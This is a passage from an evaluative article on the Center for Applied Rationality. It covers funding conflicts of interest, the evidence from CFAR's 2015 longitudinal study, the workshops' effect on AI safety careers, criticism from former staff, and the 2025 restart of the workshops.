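The best defence of the arrangement is that the field was tiny. Asked why so much of his giving went to the United States, Tallinn recalled in *Jaan Tallinn’s 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it was in the Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford. He found his collaborators there. Anyone who knew enough to judge the applicants was likely to have worked with some of them. Grace, for example, had founded AI Impacts, a research group that received $303,000 in the 2021-H1 round. Tallinn also had ties to a grantee. The Future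 of Life Institute, which received $347,000 of his money in 2020-H2, introduces him as a co-founder in *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021).

Closeness to an applicant can also make an assessor more critical. Habryka knew from talking to staff that they had lost interest in the introductory workshops, which a stranger reading CFAR's application might have missed. That is a good reason to ask such people for information, but a weaker reason to let them direct money to organisations their own projects depend on.

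The Funders had the final say, which provided a further check. Tallinn could have discounted Habryka's or Critch's opinion of CFAR if he thought either of them was biased. This protected against bias only to the extent that he looked closely at individual grants, and the process existed partly to spare him from judging every applicant himself.

Personal ties have not guaranteed CFAR large grants since then. Ethan Ashkie, who once volunteered at CFAR, has run the company that operates the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds since 2023, but the fund recommended only $5,000 for CFAR in 2026.

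## Did CFAR's workshops work?

CFAR's workshops may have helped participants think more clearly or live better, and may also have brought capable people into work on AI risk. Either could be true without the other. For example, a workshop might have little effect on most participants but still lead a few to change careers. CFAR itself collected nearly all the evidence on both questions.

### Changes in guests' lives

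The most thorough study is *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by CFAR researcher Dan Keys. It compared what participants wrote about themselves about a week before a workshop, held between February 2014 and April 2015, with what they wrote roughly a year later. Of the 196 who completed the first survey, 135 (69%) completed the second. Their average age was about 27.

Keys reported each change as an effect size, d, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the guests' scores before the workshop. A d of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. Of the 24 measures, 13 improved by a statistically significant amount and none got significantly worse. Chance alone would produce about one significant result. These are some of the changes:

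| Measure | Change (d) | Significant? |
|---|---:|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful new techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less "stuck" in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Self-efficacy (confidence in solving problems) | 0.16 | Yes |
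| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| Logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | –0.10 | No |

CFAR wrote the questions that measured the two largest changes, and its workshops taught guests which answers were good ones. For example, guests learned that it is wise to plan for obstacles, so their answers a year later may show that they planned more or only that they knew they should. Keys advised readers to put less weight on the results for planning and emotions. The significant gains on established psychological scales were smaller, between 0.12 and 0.24.

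Income and working hours, which are harder to misreport out of optimism, did not change. This is only mild evidence against the workshops, because a year is a short time for income to change and working longer hours is not always an improvement.

The study provides very little evidence about whether participants reasoned better. Keys included one logic puzzle: Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married, but most people say there is no way to know. Before the workshop, 34% of those asked got it right, and afterwards 43% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Keys also tested for three common biases, such as letting an irrelevant number sway an estimate. To keep people from answering from memory, he gave each question to half the participants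 before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. The groups were then too small for him to detect the biases even before the workshop, let alone any reduction in them.

The study also had no control group of similar people who didn't attend a workshop. For instance, participants' satisfaction with their romantic lives rose by 0.15, mainly because more of them had partners (67% a year later, up from 58%). The workshop may have helped, but people in their twenties often find partners anyway.

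Keys considered other explanations for the improvement and made a fair case against two of them. Missing replies probably mattered little. For the last two workshops, he followed up with participants until 88% had answered, and the average improvement was the same as in the whole sample. Participants also didn't seem to be improving steadily without the workshop. Conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year at that age, and participants who waited longer before the second survey had improved no more than the rest.

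Keys has a weaker answer to a third explanation, that people may sign up for a workshop when life is going badly and many would feel better a year later anyway. He asked CFAR's staff whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point, and the average guess among the five who replied was very slightly on the high side. That is thin evidence, especially since feeling stuck, a likely reason for signing up, was one of the things that improved most.

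CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, a design that addresses this problem. Keys gives its result, significant gains on brief measures of self-efficacy and emotional stability, but not its size. He warned that with few participants and many outcomes, some gains could appear by chance and would tend to look too large. Both gains appeared again in the 2015 study, which makes a fluke less likely, but they were among the smaller changes and that study had no control group. CFAR did not randomise again because it would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep some of them away for a year.

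Another result shows that comparisons without randomisation can mislead. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers, CFAR alumni were more likely than others to believe that people can change themselves substantially. Keys found no increase in this belief among the workshop participants he studied. They already scored higher before their workshop than the alumni in the survey, which suggests that people with this belief were more likely to attend.

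Ten years after the study, Salamon wrote in *What's going on at CFAR?* that "most of our stuff hasn't been verified by RCTs" (randomised controlled trials). She added that CFAR likes data but also believes in acting on intuition.

Participants did enjoy the workshops. According to CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019), those at its then latest mainline workshop gave an average rating of 9.6 out of 10 when asked whether they were glad they had come, the highest since January 2016. Many participants have also told Salamon that they made their first new friends since college, a decade or more earlier, at a workshop.

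If the workshops did improve people's lives, friendships like these may explain as much of the improvement as the techniques do. Keys counted every way a workshop might help, including through a new friend or a chance conversation. A guest at one of the free Czech workshops in 2022 welcomed CFAR's return but doubted there was any special "rationality magic". The guest likened the techniques to a time-management course combined with group coaching, and thought the shared commitment, the high fee and the choice of participants might explain much of the effect.

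### Careers in AI safety

A job at an AI safety organisation is easier to verify than a change in someone's habits of thought, but it is hard to know whether the person would have taken the job anyway. CFAR addressed this in *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (January 2017) by asking alumni what they thought they would otherwise have done.

Several of them worked at MIRI. Jessica Taylor, who led one of its two research programmes, had planned to work on machine learning at Google. She used her workshop in January 2015 to think about her career, and joined MIRI that August. She thought she would probably have joined eventually without the workshop, but put the chance that she wouldn't have at between 10% and 50%. Patrick LaVictoire guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%. Scott Garrabrant finished his doctorate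 in five months after a summer programme that CFAR ran for MIRI. Without the programme, he would most likely have joined MIRI half a year later, though he might have taken an academic post instead.

On these guesses, CFAR deserves credit for about half of LaVictoire's move and between a tenth and a half of Taylor's, plus some time saved. That is less than two full researchers gained, but more than nothing, even though both might have come anyway. CFAR's effect would be smaller if MIRI could easily have hired someone else, but MIRI's director, Nate Soares, said that from 2013 to 2016 losing a researcher would most likely have meant a smaller team. He also attributed 5–10% of MIRI's research output to CFAR's effect on his staff's personal effectiveness.

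The Future of Life Institute is a more dramatic example, though the chain of causes is longer. Four of its five founders had attended a workshop, including Tallinn, who went in March 2013. Another founder, Victoria Krakovna, had been to one of the 2011 events that preceded CFAR. That event helped draw her into the rationality community in Boston, where she met Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark. The institute's 2015 conference on AI safety led to a $10 million donation from Elon Musk for research.

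Tegmark called CFAR "instrumental" in the birth of the Future of Life Institute. Krakovna guessed that the institute would probably not have taken the form it did without the wider rationality community. But Tallinn, Tegmark and a third founder had already worked together on a conference in 2011, and some of the founders would most likely have started another project on existential risk.

All four members of the team at Arbital, a start-up building a website for discussing complicated subjects, were CFAR alumni. One co-founder, Eric Rogstad, thought that without CFAR he would have had an ordinary software job and given away a tenth of his income. The other, Alexei Andreev, said he might have taken each step towards Arbital anyway, perhaps later. CFAR included the company for its potential, since the full team had existed for less than a year.

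CFAR chose these cases because they were promising, so they show how a workshop could change a career but not how often one did. Later that year, the *2017 Impact Report* (CFAR, 2017) gave a count based on a survey of CFAR's 894 alumni. CFAR staff judged from the answers whether each person was now on a high-impact path, whether this was much better than their old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant part. They counted 159 people, or 18%, who met all three conditions.

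Far fewer than 159 had moved into AI safety research. Fifteen had worked at or with MIRI, and another 28 were preparing for technical careers in AI safety but had no job or track record in it yet. The largest group, 32 people, counted mainly because of their donations, for which the usual minimum was $5,000. Thirteen had worked for CFAR or for its summer camps for teenagers. However, about half of the alumni never answered, and CFAR counted many vague replies as showing no effect, so it may have missed people.

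CFAR then asked 29 of its most influential alumni for interviews and wrote profiles of 22. It left out five others because it seemed to have had little effect on their paths. Interviewers asked what the "counterfactual you" would be doing, partly to give people a polite way to say they would have done well without CFAR. Twelve of the 22 worked on AI safety. All twelve knew about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. The workshops seem to have sped up or settled the plans of people already interested more often than they introduced anyone to the problem.

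CFAR estimated that its special programmes on AI produced about 3.3 times as much added impact per participant as its mainline workshops. Part of the difference may be because people already keen on AI safety were more likely to choose a programme about it. But the estimate still suggests that a dollar spent on a mainline workshop did less for AI safety than a dollar spent on an AI programme, unless the AI programmes cost far more per participant.

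CFAR gave its strongest figures in *Progress Report & Future Plans* (CFAR, December 2019). Of 66 technical researchers at five leading centres of AI safety work, 38 had attended a workshop of some sort. CFAR believed that workshops had played "some non-trivial causal role" in at least 15 of the 66 careers. It made no such claim for more than half of the attendees, so attendance alone is weak evidence that a workshop affected someone's career.

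The workshops' apparent effect also depends on how the question is worded. In August 2019 CFAR reported that eight people had found full-time AI safety jobs after its AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, and roughly half of them said the workshops had played a "substantial" part. By December CFAR counted twelve people, now including those in internships, and judged that the workshops had played a "non-trivial" role for nine of them. Three of the twelve had already left those positions.

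The December report acknowledged that even in the clearest cases, neither CFAR nor the participants were good at predicting what would have happened without a workshop. Its rough guess was that about half of CFAR's total effect came from things other than career changes, such as clearer reasoning about existential risk, for which it had less evidence. It also said that MIRI had benefited most, and that anyone who thinks MIRI's work has little value should think less of CFAR's impact too.

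Some career changes may even have made matters worse. In a comment on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, one reader recalled that a workshop ten years earlier had finally prompted them to study how to make AI more capable, which they had come to regard as harmful. None of CFAR's totals subtracts people it drew away from better work, and CFAR noted in 2017 that its interviews would tend to miss them.

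### Criticism from people who knew CFAR well

Salamon has become one of the sharpest critics of the old workshops and wrote in late 2025 that she could not bring herself to run them again. Her main complaint is that she and other instructors tried to change guests without always listening to them with equal care. They also presented themselves as having more authority about how to think than she now believes they had earned. She was tired and judged guests largely by how useful they could be to AI safety, so she took little interest in what those who seemed less useful could teach her. She also worries that people who get used to following instructors' odd suggestions about their own minds become easier for a cult leader to exploit.

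Another participant in the 2025 discussion wrote that CFAR's events had often been very helpful but had also fairly often harmed people's thinking, because newcomers had too little say in the group's shared view. If that is right, some guests learned to defer at workshops meant to teach them to think for themselves. Salamon agreed that the problem is hard to fix and said this was more or less why the restart had taken five years.

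She thinks the old workshops were probably good for people on balance, particularly those who passed through briefly and kept other influences in their lives. But she suspects that some guests suffered damage that neither they nor the staff could easily see.

When readers also asked about severe mental illness, Salamon said she knew of two episodes of mania or psychosis during or soon after a workshop, among about 1,800 attendances at longer events. She knew of a third in someone who had been accepted but had not yet attended. The numbers are too small to show whether workshops raise the risk, and CFAR may not have heard of every case. CFAR now advises people with a history of either condition not to come, or at least to speak to their psychiatrist first.

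These attendance figures and Salamon's total of about 1,900 guests include some people more than once, so the number of people who might have benefited or been harmed is smaller.

Sabien raised the most serious objection. He wrote that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending the new workshops. He said he had seen firsthand that some staff members did not reliably put participants' interests first and had agendas they often kept to themselves. He didn't trust some of the people involved in the restart to look after guests in a vulnerable state. But he had had no contact with CFAR since leaving in 2019, and said he couldn't confidently predict what the new workshops would be like.

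Salamon rejected this account of the past. She said she had felt a duty of care towards participants and had generally told them when she had an aim, such as recruiting for AI safety, that affected how she dealt with them. She believed she had made mistakes in how CFAR shaped a community's beliefs but had not failed in her basic duties to individuals. Another reader objected that disclosing a conflict of interest usually doesn't make people less biased, and Salamon accepted that this might be true.

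Someone who had helped run the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops supported her but admitted to some discomfort. The staff, who were openly recruiting for MIRI, would spend days in deep personal conversation with a participant and then decide fairly quickly, in a staff meeting, that the participant was not good enough. This person knew of no case in which the staff had exploited or mistreated anyone.

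Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Sabien described no specific incidents. He said he was constrained in what he could share and did not want to damage relationships needlessly. One reader replied that a vague warning is also unfair, since nobody can answer it. Sabien also said that the problems did not seem to affect at least 95% of participants. His account would therefore be compatible with high satisfaction scores and with Keys's results, because 5% of Keys's sample is about seven people, too few to change the average noticeably.

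In the 2017 case studies, Taylor said that CFAR had made her roughly 15–20% more productive, but in October 2021 she published a much more critical post, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. It was prompted by Zoe Curzi's account of her time at Leverage Research, another Bay Area group that experimented with psychology. Some readers recognised the culture Taylor described, while others rejected the comparison with Leverage. Her post dealt mainly with the experiences of staff and close associates, so it is better evidence of harm to insiders than of the workshops' effects on ordinary participants.

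CFAR reported in 2019 that five of the 13 long-term employees who had left did so in large part because of burnout. Salamon recalls that many staff worked more than 60 hours a week. She made the instructors part-time partly to protect their health and partly so that they could question CFAR without risking their livelihoods.

### The restart and its first results

Salamon wrote that most people who contacted her about the restart were enthusiastic, although some old friends and colleagues had doubts. Two former instructors, Adam Scholl and Renshin (also known as Lauren Lee), welcomed it publicly. So did Leah, who had taught at CFAR for a year and used to describe the job as teaching "defensive driving for your brain". One former staff member credited CFAR with lasting gains in confidence, practical sense and willingness to disagree. People who comment on a CFAR announcement are more likely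 than most alumni to care about it, so we can't judge from their praise how the typical participant fared.

Salamon came away from the November 2025 workshop relieved. She felt relaxed around the guests, and her colleague Jack Carroll said that for the first time he had liked them instead of feeling "at war". Exercises similar to Questing had once left many participants feeling hurried or even attacked, but this time the mood was friendly. She concluded that the problem of instructors' power over guests "looks solved".

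The exit survey results are early opinions from the people whose conduct was in question. Participants who defer too much to their instructors may not notice it, and are unlikely to complain in an exit survey. At that point, no one could yet know whether the workshop would change how participants lived or thought a year later.

When Salamon announced the new workshops, she asked readers what data CFAR should collect. One suggested that several rationality groups give everyone who attends their events the same test, made up of problems with right answers instead of questions about how rational people feel. Groups that only hold social meetings could serve as a comparison. People who choose a CFAR workshop may already differ from those who go to a meetup, but the test would at least measure reasoning, which Keys's study barely did.
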